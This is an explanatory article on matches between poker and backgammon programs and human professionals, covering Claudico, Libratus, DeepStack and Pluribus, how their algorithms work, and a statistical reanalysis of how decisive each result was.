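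Matches between programs show progress since then. Achim (2007), writing on a GNU Backgammon mailing list, analysed series that apparently ran to 1,000 contests each. His figures imply that GNU Backgammon won about 59% against JellyFish but only about 51% against Snowie. He put the lead over Snowie at 1.39 standard errors, but he seems to have divided the gap between the two programs' wins by the standard error of one program's wins, which is half that of the gap. If so, the lead was only about 0.7 standard errors, too small to show which program was better.

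The lead over JellyFish is about six standard errors on the corrected calculation. TD-Gammon was already close to the best people in the 1990s, and programs have clearly improved since the first JellyFish, so engines are probably ahead now. This evidence is indirect because people have improved too, partly by studying with the programs. Peter Ellis, in *Skill v luck in determining backgammon winners* (2016), calls eXtreme Gammon, GNU Backgammon and Snowie the best backgammon players on the planet. Players use them to find their own mistakes.

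The size of the lead in rating points is much less certain. Suppose an engine is 100 points ahead of a top player on the FIBS scale, the rating system used above for the Villa match. Under the FIBS formula, their chances of winning would be as follows.

| Points needed to win the match | Engine's chance | Top player's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 47% |
| 7 | 58% | 42% |
| 25 | 64% | 36% |

Such a gap would be hard to detect from ratings. Zare (2002) estimated that a player's FIBS rating varies with a standard deviation of about 42 points even if the player's skill stays the same and everyone else's rating is correct. The standard deviation of the difference between two such ratings would be about 59 points, so luck could make a 100-point gap disappear or double.

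The formula probably overstates the engine's chances in long matches. OpenGammon's *Win Probability by PR Difference* groups more than 3.3 million online matches by the gap between the players' performance ratings (PR), a common measure of error rate. At the widest gaps, the better player won about 67% of one-point matches and 83% of 13-point matches. Under the FIBS formula, a player who won 67% of one-point matches would win 93% of 13-point matches. The better player's advantage therefore grew more slowly with match length than the formula predicts, as in Williams's data.

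Those widest gaps are mostly between strong and weak players, so a top player should do better than that against an engine. If the advantage grows at the same slower rate when the gap is small, an engine with a 53% chance of beating a top player in a one-point match would have about a 56% chance in a match to 13 points, rather than the 60% the formula gives.

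## Libratus: two-player poker over 120,000 hands

Poker programs reached the level of the best human players about twenty years after backgammon programs did. The first match between a poker program and top specialists in no-limit hold'em took place at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh from 24 April to 8 May 2015. Claudico, a program by Noam Brown, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 20,000 hands of two-player poker against each of four professionals: Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk. The humans finished 732,713 chips ahead over the 80,000 hands. The big blind was 100 chips, so they won 9.16 big blinds per hundred hands. Li won 529,033 chips, Polk 213,671 and Kim 70,491, while Les lost 80,482.

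### A disputed tie

The university announced a statistical tie because the humans' lead was not quite large enough to be statistically significant (Spice and Watts, 2015, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*). Polk disagreed, saying that he wouldn't call it a tie and that the humans had the edge (Crowe, 2015, *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*).

Both sides had the same numbers. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition*, reports that the result was significant at the 90% level but not at the 95% level, and calls it a relatively decisive win for the humans. If the test was two-sided, equally good players would finish at least this far apart between 5% and 10% of the time. That implies a standard error of about 5 big blinds per hundred hands, so the humans' true edge could plausibly have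 been anywhere from slightly below zero to about 19. The match didn't prove at the 95% level that the humans were better, but it also didn't show that the humans and the program were about equal, as "tie" suggests. Someone who began with no opinion about who was better should have ended up at least 95% sure that it was the humans.

Sandholm also pointed out that the lead was less than half of 1% of the $170 million in play money that the players had bet. That percentage has no bearing on who was better, because the amount bet grows in proportion to the number of hands. A player with a steady edge would still have won the same tiny share after a million hands, when nobody could doubt the edge was real.

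To reduce luck, the organisers gave each professional a partner in another room who played the same hands with the cards reversed, so when one human had good cards, Claudico had them against the other. The humans' lead still grew unevenly. Crowe (2015), in *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI*, reported a lead of 626,892 chips after 42,100 hands, a rate of 14.9 big blinds per hundred hands. Over the remaining 37,900 hands, the humans gained only 2.8 per hundred. The programmers had changed Claudico during the match, which may have helped, but the two rates differ by little more than one standard error, so luck could also explain the difference.

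### Bets that Claudico misread

Claudico's worst mistakes came from the way it simplified the game. A player with 20,000 chips can bet almost any whole number of them, which is too many options for a program to plan for separately, so Claudico had a strategy for only a few bet sizes. It treated any other bet as one of the two nearest sizes, chosen at random. If an opponent bet 100 chips into a pot of 500, and the nearest options were to check or to bet a quarter of the pot, Claudico treated the bet as a check one time in six.

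After such a misreading, Claudico used the wrong pot size in its decisions. In one hand, it had put in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips but played as if it had put in about 7,000, and it folded an ace and a four. According to Ganzfried, a call needed to win about 25% of the time to be profitable, and it would have won about 33% of the time against the opponent's pair of nines. Polk considered these errors Claudico's biggest weakness. They were rare, but the professionals knew about them and could bet odd amounts to cause them.

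Claudico also made huge bluffs with badly chosen cards. A bluff is more likely to work when the bluffer holds a card that the opponent would need for a very strong hand, and Claudico largely did not account for this. Its programmers removed the largest bets partway through the match. Kim later told Ganzfried that, according to the players' analysis, Claudico had been making money on those bets.

### Learning from regret

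For the rematch, Brown and Sandholm scrapped Claudico and built Libratus, which had three main parts. The first computed a blueprint strategy, a rough plan for the whole game, before the match. During each hand, a subgame solver worked out the later betting rounds in much more detail. Overnight, a self-improver filled gaps in the blueprint that the professionals had been probing.

Libratus computed its blueprint by counterfactual regret minimisation, a form of self-play. For each action available at a decision, the program keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better that action would have done than the program's actual mix of actions. In Brown and Sandholm's description, one player tries every action in each simulated hand, while the other player's actions are drawn at random from their current strategy. The program averages the results of the first player's actions, weighted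 by how likely that player was to choose each one. It then subtracts this average from each action's result and adds the difference to that action's regret. In the most common version, the player next chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets.

The Fergusons' betting game from the first section is small enough to work through by hand. With a losing card, Player I loses one dollar if he checks. If he bluffs, he wins one dollar when Player II folds and loses three when she calls. He starts with no regrets, so he bluffs half the time. Suppose Player II calls, folds, folds and calls in the first four simulated hands in which Player I has a losing card.

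| Hand | Chance of bluffing | Player II's reply | Result of checking | Result of bluffing | Weighted average | Total regret, checking | Total regret, bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Call | −1 | −3 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0% | Fold | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 50% | Fold | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 4 | 100% | Call | −1 | −3 | −3 | +2 | +2 |

In the first hand, checking did one dollar better than the average of −2 dollars, and bluffing did one dollar worse. Only checking now has positive regret, so Player I never bluffs in the second hand. In that hand Player II would have folded to a bluff, which would have earned Player I two dollars more than checking, so the two regrets are equal again.

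His strategy swings between never bluffing and always bluffing, and it may never settle, but its average over all the simulated hands improves. Player II updates her own regrets at the same time. If he bluffs with more than one losing card in four, calling pays her better than folding, so she calls more often and his bluffs start to lose money. If he bluffs less, she folds more and the bluffs become profitable. Over many hands, his average approaches the equilibrium of bluffing with one losing card in four, and hers approaches calling half the time.

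This works because each player's average regret shrinks towards zero. Once it is close to zero, neither player has much to gain by changing strategy, so their average strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium. The proof covers two-player zero-sum games.

### Limit hold'em, essentially solved

In limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, a program can apply this method to the whole game. The two-player version has about 10¹³ decision points. A program called Cepheus essentially solved it in 2015, according to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017).

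"Essentially" meant that the strategy's remaining flaws were too small for anyone to expose in a lifetime of play. Suppose someone plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands, with a standard deviation of 5 big blinds per hand (bets are smaller than in no-limit). The standard error of their average result would be 5 / √61,000,000, or about 0.0006 big blinds. Even an opponent who knew the perfect counter-strategy would need an edge of about 0.001 big blinds per hand to have an even chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that they were winning.

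A program had already beaten professionals at two-player poker, but in matches too short to prove much. In 2007, a program called Polaris played four 500-hand matches against professionals, with the cards reversed as in the Claudico match. It won one, tied one and lost two. In 2008, an improved version played six matches, winning three, losing two and tying one.

### Shrinking the game

Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many for any computer to visit them all. Libratus computed its blueprint for a smaller game of about 10¹² decision points, in which similar situations share a strategy. For example, it treated bets of $500 and $501 as the same. On the last betting round, it sorted 2.4 billion card combinations into 1.25 million groups. It kept every combination separate in the first two rounds, where there are far fewer.

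Brown and Sandholm also made learning about three times as fast by having the program skip actions that had built up very negative regret. They report in *Libratus* that the project used about 25 million core hours of computing (a core hour is one processor core running for one hour). About 13 million of those went to experiments and testing and 6 million to the blueprint.

The blueprint alone was no better than earlier programs. It lost to Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 computer poker competition, by 8 mbb/game, with a 95% margin of error of 15. The complete program beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 mbb/game, with a margin of 28.

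### Making sure the opponent gains nothing

Most of that improvement came from the subgame solver. When a hand reached the third betting round, Libratus stopped following the blueprint and computed a new strategy for the rest of the hand, treating every combination of cards separately.

A chess program can analyse the current position without considering how it arose, but a poker program's best play depends on which cards the opponent is likely to have, and so on what the opponent would have done earlier with other cards. Claudico had also recomputed its strategy for the last round, assuming that the opponent had followed the blueprint up to that point. Ganzfried uses a version of rock-paper-scissors to show what can go wrong. One player chooses first and keeps the choice secret. If the second player assumes that the first picks each option a third of the time, rock, paper and scissors all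 do equally well. A solver could therefore recommend rock every time, and an opponent who noticed would switch to paper.

Libratus got around this by adding a choice for an imaginary opponent at the start of the subgame. With each possible hand, the opponent can take the amount that hand could expect to win under the blueprint and stop, or play on against Libratus's new strategy. Suppose an opponent with a pair of aces could expect to win 3 big blinds from this point under the blueprint. If the new strategy would let the opponent win 4, the opponent plays on, and the solver has to count the extra loss. The solver therefore looks for a strategy that leaves the opponent no better off than under the blueprint with any hand.

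Brown and Sandholm tested the idea in reduced versions of poker, small enough for them to calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent could win. In the table, "unsafe" solving means solving the subgame without this protection. All figures are in mbb/game.

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
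| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving did best in the small game but made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable in the large one. Safe solving reduced exploitability in all three games.

In the full game, the protection was only approximate. Libratus used estimates of what each of the opponent's hands was worth instead of strict upper limits, which made it play too cautiously. Brown and Sandholm prove that if every estimate is within Δ of the true value, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy that differs from the blueprint only in those subgames. Libratus also used unsafe solving once per hand, when play first reached the third betting round, because it did well there in practice and needed less preparation.

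The solver also dealt with Claudico's problem. When an opponent bet an amount missing from its plan, Libratus solved a new subgame that included that exact bet. In a small test game, this cut exploitability from 1,465 to 119 mbb/game. Libratus also changed its own bet sizes slightly from hand to hand, so its opponents had to keep adapting.

### Repairs overnight

In the first two rounds, Libratus mostly followed the blueprint and rounded off unusual bets. The four professionals looked for bet sizes that it handled badly. Each night, the self-improver picked three bet sizes, favouring those that the professionals had used often and that were far from any size already in the blueprint. It then computed a proper reply to each and added the replies to the blueprint.

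A program can also learn from its opponents by modeling their habits and exploiting their mistakes. If someone folds too often, it can bluff more. But this moves the program away from equilibrium, and an opponent who notices can exploit the change. Libratus was designed mainly to be hard to beat. It used the professionals' bets to find where its own strategy lacked detail, and the repairs generally worked against any opponent. Some, however, assumed that an opponent would keep using a particular bet size, so Brown and Sandholm say only that Libratus avoided exploiting opponents "to a first approximation". The program used those repairs only while the opponent chose that bet size most of the time.

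Brown and Sandholm report that Libratus chose which parts of its strategy to repair based on how common a bet was and how badly the strategy covered it. Communications of the ACM described the program as constantly evaluating its strategies and changing those that were not productive, which makes it sound as if it reacted to winning and losing.

### The match of January 2017

The rematch ran for 20 days, from 11 to 30 January 2017, again at the Rivers Casino. Kim and Les returned, and Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou replaced Li and Polk. All four specialised in two-player no-limit hold'em. Each was guaranteed $20,000 from a $200,000 prize fund, and they divided the other $120,000 according to their results. Throughout the match, they studied the program and planned together. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that they began to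 bet more aggressively early in the hand, and Sandholm thought they wanted to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus was strongest.

After 120,000 hands, Libratus was ahead by 1,766,250 chips, or 147 mbb/game (thousandths of a big blind per hand). This equals 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/game, and professionals consider an edge of 50 mbb/game sizable.

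Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that if the two sides had been equally good, a result this lopsided would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening. Libratus also finished ahead of each of the four players individually, but only narrowly against Kim. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), which introduced a later program called ReBeL, reports that Libratus beat him by 29 mbb/game, with a standard error of 78. Even after twenty days of play, that margin is too small to show that Libratus was better than Kim in particular, although its win over the four together makes that likely.

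### How often Libratus would lose a shorter match

The p-value also gives an estimate of the luck in a single hand. A two-sided p-value of 0.0002 corresponds to a lead of about 3.7 standard errors. By the square-root rule, the standard deviation of a single hand is therefore 0.147 × √120,000 / 3.7, or roughly 14 big blinds, almost a hundred times the edge. The ReBeL paper gives Libratus's standard error as 39 mbb/game, which implies a standard deviation of 13.5 big blinds.

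With an edge of 0.147 and a standard deviation of 14, Libratus's chances against the same specialists would be as follows.

| Hands | Average lead (big blinds) | Standard deviation of the lead | Chance that Libratus is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 140 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 147 | 443 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1,470 | 1,400 | 85% |
| 30,000 | 4,410 | 2,425 | 97% |
| 120,000 | 17,640 | 4,850 | over 99.9% |

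Libratus was probably the best poker player in the world in January 2017, but it would still lose nearly half of its 100-hand sessions against top specialists. It would also lose more than a third of 1,000-hand matches, which take a couple of days at a single table. It would need to play about 24,500 hands to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead.

The edge of 147 mbb/game is an estimate from one match, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68 to 226. Libratus's chance of being ahead after 10,000 hands is 69% if the true edge is 68 and 95% if it is 226. After 100 hands, the chance is between 52% and 56% across this range.

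The calculation also treats the hands as independent, with the same edge throughout, although Libratus was fixing weaknesses in its strategy and the professionals were adapting. Brown and Sandholm make the same assumption and offer their confidence figures mainly to give a sense of the variance. The bell curve fits short sessions only roughly, since a player can lose 200 big blinds in a single hand.

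The formula is useless for a single hand. It gives 50.4%, but even a perfect player can lose most hands, as Player I does in the Fergusons' game.

The standard deviation can also be used to check matches between people. Ganzfried mentions two well-known challenges over 15,000 hands each, in which Kim beat Nick Frame by 13.87 big blinds per hundred hands and Polk beat Ben Sulsky by 24.67. If those hands varied as much as Libratus's did, the standard error was about 11.4 big blinds per hundred. Polk's lead was a little over two standard errors. Kim's was only 1.2, which is weaker evidence than the humans had against Claudico.

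### DeepStack and weaker opponents

Libratus beat players who specialised in this game. DeepStack, a program from the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, faced a broader group shortly before the Libratus match. In November and December 2016, it played 44,852 hands online against 33 professionals from 17 countries and won 492 mbb/game, more than three times Libratus's margin. Adjusted for luck with AIVAT, the estimate was 486 mbb/game.

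DeepStack solved the rest of the hand afresh before each decision instead of starting from a blueprint. To do this, it needed to keep only two lists. One gave the probability that it held each possible hand, given how it had played. The other limited how much the opponent should be able to win with each possible hand, much like the way out that Libratus's solver offers. Solving to the end would have taken too long, so DeepStack looked a few actions ahead and used a neural network to estimate what each hand would be worth from there. The researchers trained the network on millions of randomly generated poker situations. DeepStack could solve for a decision in under five seconds on one gaming graphics card, whereas Libratus used about 600 nodes of a supercomputer.

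The size of DeepStack's win is weaker evidence of how it would do against the best players. Brown and Sandholm point out that its opponents were not specialists in two-player poker. Only 11 of the 33 completed the requested 3,000 hands, and only the top three could win a prize, so the rest may not have tried very hard. Against those who finished, the adjusted margin was 394 mbb/game. DeepStack beat ten of the 11 by a statistically significant margin, but its estimated lead of 70 mbb/game over the best of them was not significant.

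DeepStack's edge was more than three times as large as Libratus's, but it could still lose a short match. Moravčík and colleagues report that its unadjusted result was over four standard errors from zero. If that means between four and five, the standard deviation was between 21 and 26 big blinds per hand. This is much more than in the Libratus match, perhaps because DeepStack's opponents played more wildly. DeepStack's chance of being ahead after 1,000 hands would then be about 75%, compared with 63% for Libratus against the specialists. After 10,000 hands, it would be between 97% and 99%.

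DeepStack's developers also tested how much a program could lose to an opponent who knows its strategy. Their method uses the program's probabilities for every action to look for profitable replies, which gives a minimum for that loss. Slumbot, one of the strongest programs of 2016, could lose at least 4,020 mbb/game, more than five times what a player loses by folding every hand. The method found no way to beat DeepStack, though one may exist, because the method only searches for simple replies. Slumbot's result shows that a program can beat nearly all its usual opponents and still have large weaknesses that they never find.

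### Two-player poker since then

ReBeL reached a similar level in 2020 with much less knowledge of poker built in. It beat Kim by 165 mbb/game over 7,500 hands, with a luck-adjusted standard error of 69, and took under two seconds a hand. Libratus had beaten him by 29 mbb/game, and given the standard errors, the difference could easily be luck. The researchers kept the poker code private, partly because people could have used it to cheat.

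The strongest program of recent years may be a commercial agent from GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training tools. It also computes its strategy during play. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) reports that it beat Slumbot in 2022 by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands over 150,000 hands, and the company claims that this makes it the strongest agent in no-limit hold'em. ReBeL had beaten Slumbot by only 4.5 per hundred, but the difference doesn't prove that GTO Wizard's agent would beat ReBeL, particularly because Slumbot was so exploitable.

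General-purpose language models still lose to GTO Wizard's poker agent. In tests reported in *PokerSkill* (May 2026), GPT-5.5 lost 132 mbb/hand to the agent and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 170. When the researchers gave the models a library of poker rules and advice, the losses fell to 57 and 87. The library alone, playing by fixed rules without a language model, lost 132. Slumbot, a former champion program, had lost 194 to the same agent, so the language models may already be better than Slumbot, though the comparison is indirect.

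*PokerSkill* reports tests of at least 5,000 hands each, adjusted for luck. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) reports results for language models that played only 100 hands each against Slumbot. GPT-5 lost 0.73 big blinds a hand, while GPT-5-mini won 2.36 and Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, won 1.54. If results vary as much from hand to hand as they did in the Libratus match, each average has a standard error of about 1.4 big blinds, nearly ten times Libratus's edge over the specialists.

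## Pluribus: six-player poker over 10,000 hands

Libratus and DeepStack each faced one opponent at a time, but most people play poker against several. In 2019, Brown and Sandholm presented Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em. In its main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against tables of five professionals. It lost chips overall, but after correcting for luck, Brown and Sandholm concluded that it was stronger than the professionals.

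### What changes with more than two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player loses through a mistake goes to the other. With three players, one player's mistake can help the second and hurt the third. Suppose one player calls too often. Her calls lose money on average, but they also defeat some bluffs by an opponent playing an equilibrium strategy, and a third player with a better hand may collect from both. At an equilibrium, she can't gain by changing strategy alone, but another player can lose money if she does.

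The Lemonade Stand Game from the first section shows a second difficulty, which is that a player cannot calculate which equilibrium the others will choose. *Let's Read*, a forum post about Pluribus, describes a version with twelve places arranged like the numbers on a clock. Three players who want to be far apart could stand at 12, 4 and 8, or at 1, 5 and 9, or at 2, 6 and 10. Suppose each player picks a different equilibrium and they end up at 12, 1 and 6. All three have followed an equilibrium strategy, yet two of them are next to each other.

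An equilibrium may also be impossible to compute in practice. For two-player games that are not zero-sum, nobody knows an algorithm that finds one in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the game's size. Brown and Sandholm point out that three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard. Any two-player game can be made into one by adding a dummy player who makes no decisions and whose gains or losses offset those of the other two, and solving the new game would solve the original. With more than two players, the best algorithms guaranteed to find an equilibrium can handle only a handful of strategies per player.

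Brown and Sandholm therefore stopped aiming for an equilibrium and tried to build a program that beat professionals in practice. They computed its blueprint strategy with counterfactual regret minimisation, the self-play method behind Libratus. Each player's average regret still shrinks towards zero in a six-player game, but the resulting strategies need not form an equilibrium.

Poker may be an easy case among multiplayer games. Good players fold most hands early, so few usually remain for the later rounds. The rules also forbid players to team up. A commenter on the forum post suggested that because poker players don't cooperate much, a near-equilibrium strategy is enough to get rich playing against them. Pluribus's success would be a poor guide to games where the other players could form an alliance.

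### Four ways to continue

Once a hand reached the third betting round, Libratus solved it to the end. Doing this with six players takes too much computation, particularly in the second round, so Pluribus often has to stop its search early and estimate what the rest of the hand is worth.

A chess program does this by giving each position at the edge of its search a fixed value. Using fixed values in poker means assuming that opponents won't adapt, which is the assumption that caused the rock-paper-scissors solver's error in the Libratus section.

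Pluribus lets every player still in the hand choose among four strategies for the rest of it. These are the blueprint and three versions of it that lean towards folding, calling and raising respectively. Each version multiplies the blueprint's probability of the favoured action by five, then rescales the probabilities so that they add to 100% (Brown and Sandholm, 2019, *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*). If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, the version that leans towards folding folds 56% of the time, calls 28% and raises 17%.

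The players choose without seeing each other's choices, and they can mix the four strategies. The search treats the choice as one more move in the game. If Pluribus's plan relies too heavily on bluffing, for example, a simulated opponent can switch to the strategy that calls more often, and the search takes the resulting losses into account. Pluribus gives itself this choice too, unlike an earlier two-player program that gave it only to the opponent and played too defensively as a result.

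How far Pluribus looks ahead depends on the betting round and the number of players. A search in the first round runs to the end of that round. In the second round, if more than two players began it, the search stops at the start of the third round or after the second raise, whichever comes first. In all other cases, the search runs to the end of the hand. Brown and Sandholm estimate that stopping early reduced the computing and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

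### Planning for hands it doesn't hold

Before acting, Pluribus works out what it would do with each of the 1,326 pairs of cards it could have. It also tracks how likely each pair would seem to an outside observer who knew its strategy. Suppose it could hold two aces in six ways or a weak hand in 24 ways. If it bets with all the aces and a quarter of the weak hands, the observer should think aces and weak hands equally likely after a bet.

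After balancing its play across all these hands, Pluribus picks an action at random, using the probabilities for the hand it actually holds. Chris Ferguson, who played against it, said it was very hard to tell what kind of hand it had.

Pluribus also estimates what its opponents hold by assuming that they have played as it would have in their place. This is the "unsafe" solving described in the Libratus section, which a clever opponent might exploit. To reduce this risk, Pluribus starts each new search from the beginning of the current betting round, so the solver can account for opponents who may have played that round differently. Brown and Sandholm report that unsafe search, done carefully, tends to beat the safer methods in direct matches and is about four times as fast in six-player poker.

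### A $144 blueprint

Pluribus computed its blueprint in eight days on one 64-core server, using 12,400 core hours. The Libratus blueprint took nearly 500 times as many. Brown and Sandholm estimated the cost of the Pluribus blueprint at about $144 at cloud prices of the time. That estimate excludes the research that made it possible. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Sandholm's team had worked on computer poker for more than 16 years.

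During play, Pluribus ran on two processors with less than 128 gigabytes of memory. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics processors. Pluribus averaged 20 seconds a hand when playing copies of itself, about twice as fast as professionals usually play.

### Two experiments with professionals

In the first experiment, one copy of Pluribus played against five people. The organisers chose the five each day, based on availability, from a pool of 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The players completed 10,000 hands over 12 days. They knew which player was Pluribus but saw each other only under aliases, which stayed the same so that they could study one another's habits. They could take as long as they liked over a decision but could not use software or collude.

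The organisers divided $50,000 among the professionals. The standard rate was $1 a hand, but it ranged from $0.40 to $1.60 depending on the player's results after an adjustment for luck. This gave the professionals a reason to play well throughout, because a lucky day would add little to their pay.

In the second experiment, one person played against five copies of Pluribus. Ferguson, a former world champion and one of the two Fergusons behind the betting game in the first section, played 5,000 hands, as did Darren Elias, who holds four World Poker Tour titles. Each received $2,000, and whoever did better against the program received another $2,000. The copies could not team up, because Pluribus doesn't adapt to its opponents or know who they are.

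| Experiment | Hands | Pluribus's lead (mbb/game) | Standard error | p-value, one-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Five copies, one professional (both players) | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |
| Elias only | 5,000 | 40 | 22 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson only | 5,000 | 25 | 20 | 0.107 |

All these figures include a correction for luck. By a one-tailed test, a program with no edge would do at least as well as Pluribus did in the first experiment about once in 36 tries. A two-tailed test, which also counts equally large losses, would give a p-value of 0.056, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the choice of test determines whether the result is statistically significant. The one-tailed test is reasonable if the only question is whether Pluribus makes a profit.

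The result against Ferguson was not significant on either test. A player exactly as good as Pluribus would lose by at least that much about one time in nine. Ferguson lost less than Elias, and Brown and Sandholm suggest that this could reflect luck, skill or his cautious habit of folding in unfamiliar situations. The difference between their losses is only about half its standard error, so luck alone could explain it.

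### How AIVAT removes luck

The correction, AIVAT, is the same kind of method as the luck adjustment for backgammon. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) extended earlier methods to correct for the program's own random choices as well as the deal. This is possible because researchers can get the exact probability of every action the program might have taken, which they can't do for a person.

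The Fergusons' betting game shows how it works. Suppose the program is Player I and uses the equilibrium strategy from the first section, so it bets on half of all hands. It can win or lose up to three dollars on a single hand.

The first step replaces the actual result with an average over the cards the program could have held, given its action. When it bets, it has a winning card two-thirds of the time. If Player II calls, it wins three dollars with a winning card and loses three with a losing one, for an average gain of one dollar. If she folds, it gains one dollar whatever it holds. When it checks, it always has a losing card and loses one dollar.

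The second step removes the luck in whether the program happened to bet or check. On average, betting wins a dollar and checking loses a dollar. The program does each half the time, so its average result before the choice is zero, and AIVAT subtracts one dollar after a bet and adds one after a check.

| What happens | Actual result | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
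| Program checks | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Program bets, Player II folds | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Program bets with a winning card, Player II calls | +3 | +1 | 0 |
| Program bets with a losing card, Player II calls | −3 | +1 | 0 |

The corrected result is zero on every hand, which equals what the program's strategy earns on average. The correction reduces the standard deviation from about $1.73 a hand to zero, so one hand would be enough to measure the program's strength.

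In real poker, AIVAT needs an estimate of what each action is worth, and it can't remove luck from the opponents' choices, because nobody knows the probabilities behind them. As in backgammon, poor estimates leave more scatter in the results but don't favour either side. If someone had mistakenly valued betting at three dollars in the example, the corrections would be minus two dollars after a bet and plus two after a check, which still average zero.

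Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands of two-player no-limit hold'em between copies of a weak program. It cut the standard deviation from about 13 big blinds per hand to about 4, so the same precision needed about a tenth as many hands. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game built for research, they had nearly perfect estimates, and the method cut the standard deviation by 99.8% in self-play. The reduction was 75% against an opponent that called or raised at random, for which the estimates were less suitable.

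### A loss in chips

*Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports an uncorrected loss for Pluribus of 70 mbb/game in the match against five professionals, with a standard error of 88. Over 10,000 hands, that is about 700 big blinds, or $70,000 in play money with a big blind of $100.

AIVAT reduced the standard error from 88 to 25 mbb/game. Over 10,000 hands, these errors correspond to standard deviations of 8.8 and 2.5 big blinds per hand. Without AIVAT, the experiment would have needed about 124,000 hands for the same precision, slightly more than were played in the Libratus match.

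The correction moved the result by 118 mbb/game, a large shift but not large enough to cast doubt on the method. If the luck it removed was unrelated to the luck that remained, the removed part had a standard deviation of about √(88² − 25²), or 84 mbb/game. Pluribus would then have luck this bad or worse about one time in 12.

The first announcements did not make this clear. Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker* stated that if each chip were worth a dollar, the program would have won about $5 a hand and made about $1,000 an hour against five people. Those figures come from the corrected average of 48 mbb/game. In actual chips, at the same dollar value, Pluribus lost about $7 a hand. Brown told a reporter for Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that the bot "was making a lot of money" when it sat down with humans, which is true only of its expected winnings.

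If Pluribus's true edge is 48 mbb/game and the standard deviation is 8.8 big blinds, the square-root rule gives these chances of finishing ahead in actual chips.

| Hands | Chance that Pluribus is ahead |
|---|---|
| 100 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 71% |
| 120,000 | 97% |

Pluribus would need to play about 91,000 hands to have a 95% chance of being ahead, compared with roughly 24,500 for Libratus. Results varied less from hand to hand in six-player poker, but Pluribus's estimated edge was only a third as large as Libratus's.

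### Can anyone check the correction?

The hand records from the match are public, but Pluribus's strategy is not. Kim and Sandholm could therefore correct only for luck in the cards, which reduces the noise much less than a correction that also uses the strategy. An established method estimated that Pluribus lost 98 mbb/game, with a standard error of 85, and their own method estimated a loss of 22, with a standard error of 75. Both estimates are consistent with the published win rate of 48 mbb/game and with no edge at all, so outsiders have to take the published figure largely on trust.

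Kim and Sandholm also found a way to abuse this kind of correction, which is unbiased only if the analyst fixes the estimates before seeing the data. When they instead fitted the estimates to the Pluribus hands to minimise the scatter, every player at the table appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/game, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. By tailoring the estimates to one player at a time, they could make any player appear to have won or to have lost, with p-values of practically zero in both cases.

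They write that Brown and Sandholm's results were correct and that they know of no published use of AIVAT that made this mistake. Sandholm is hardly neutral, since he helped build Pluribus. Still, Burch and colleagues used values from a program's self-play, which exist before anyone has seen the match and so leave little room for this kind of manipulation.

### Was "superhuman" justified?

The 95% confidence interval for Pluribus's edge in the first experiment runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/game. From that result alone, someone with no prior opinion should have been about 97% sure that the program was profitable at that table. If Pluribus had no edge in either the first or the second experiment, the chance of two results this good together would be about 1 in 500, so it very likely played better than these professionals did on average.

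Making a profit is a lower standard than "superhuman" suggests. Six-player poker is zero-sum, so a profit for Pluribus means only that its five human opponents lost money in total. The strongest of the 13 players might still have been better than the program.

The supplementary materials identify the professionals by letter and give their results after a modest correction for luck. Participant A won 142 mbb/game over 9,121 hands, three times Pluribus's corrected rate, but with a standard error of 86. Participant B lost 87 mbb/game over 7,512 hands, with a standard error of 88. None of the 13 results was two standard errors from zero, and together they vary no more than they would from luck alone. Ten thousand hands were too few to show which professional was best, and therefore too few to show that Pluribus was better than that player.

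The professionals' opinions partly support the stronger claim. Michael Gagliano, one of the 13, said the program made several plays that humans don't make at all, especially in its bet sizes. Its results also stayed fairly steady over the 12 days, which suggests that the players found no serious weakness. Brown and Sandholm note that Pluribus hardly ever entered a hand by just calling the big blind, which matches long-standing expert advice, but that it often made "donk bets", which experts had considered a typical amateur mistake. In a donk bet, a player who ended the previous round by calling opens the next one with a bet.

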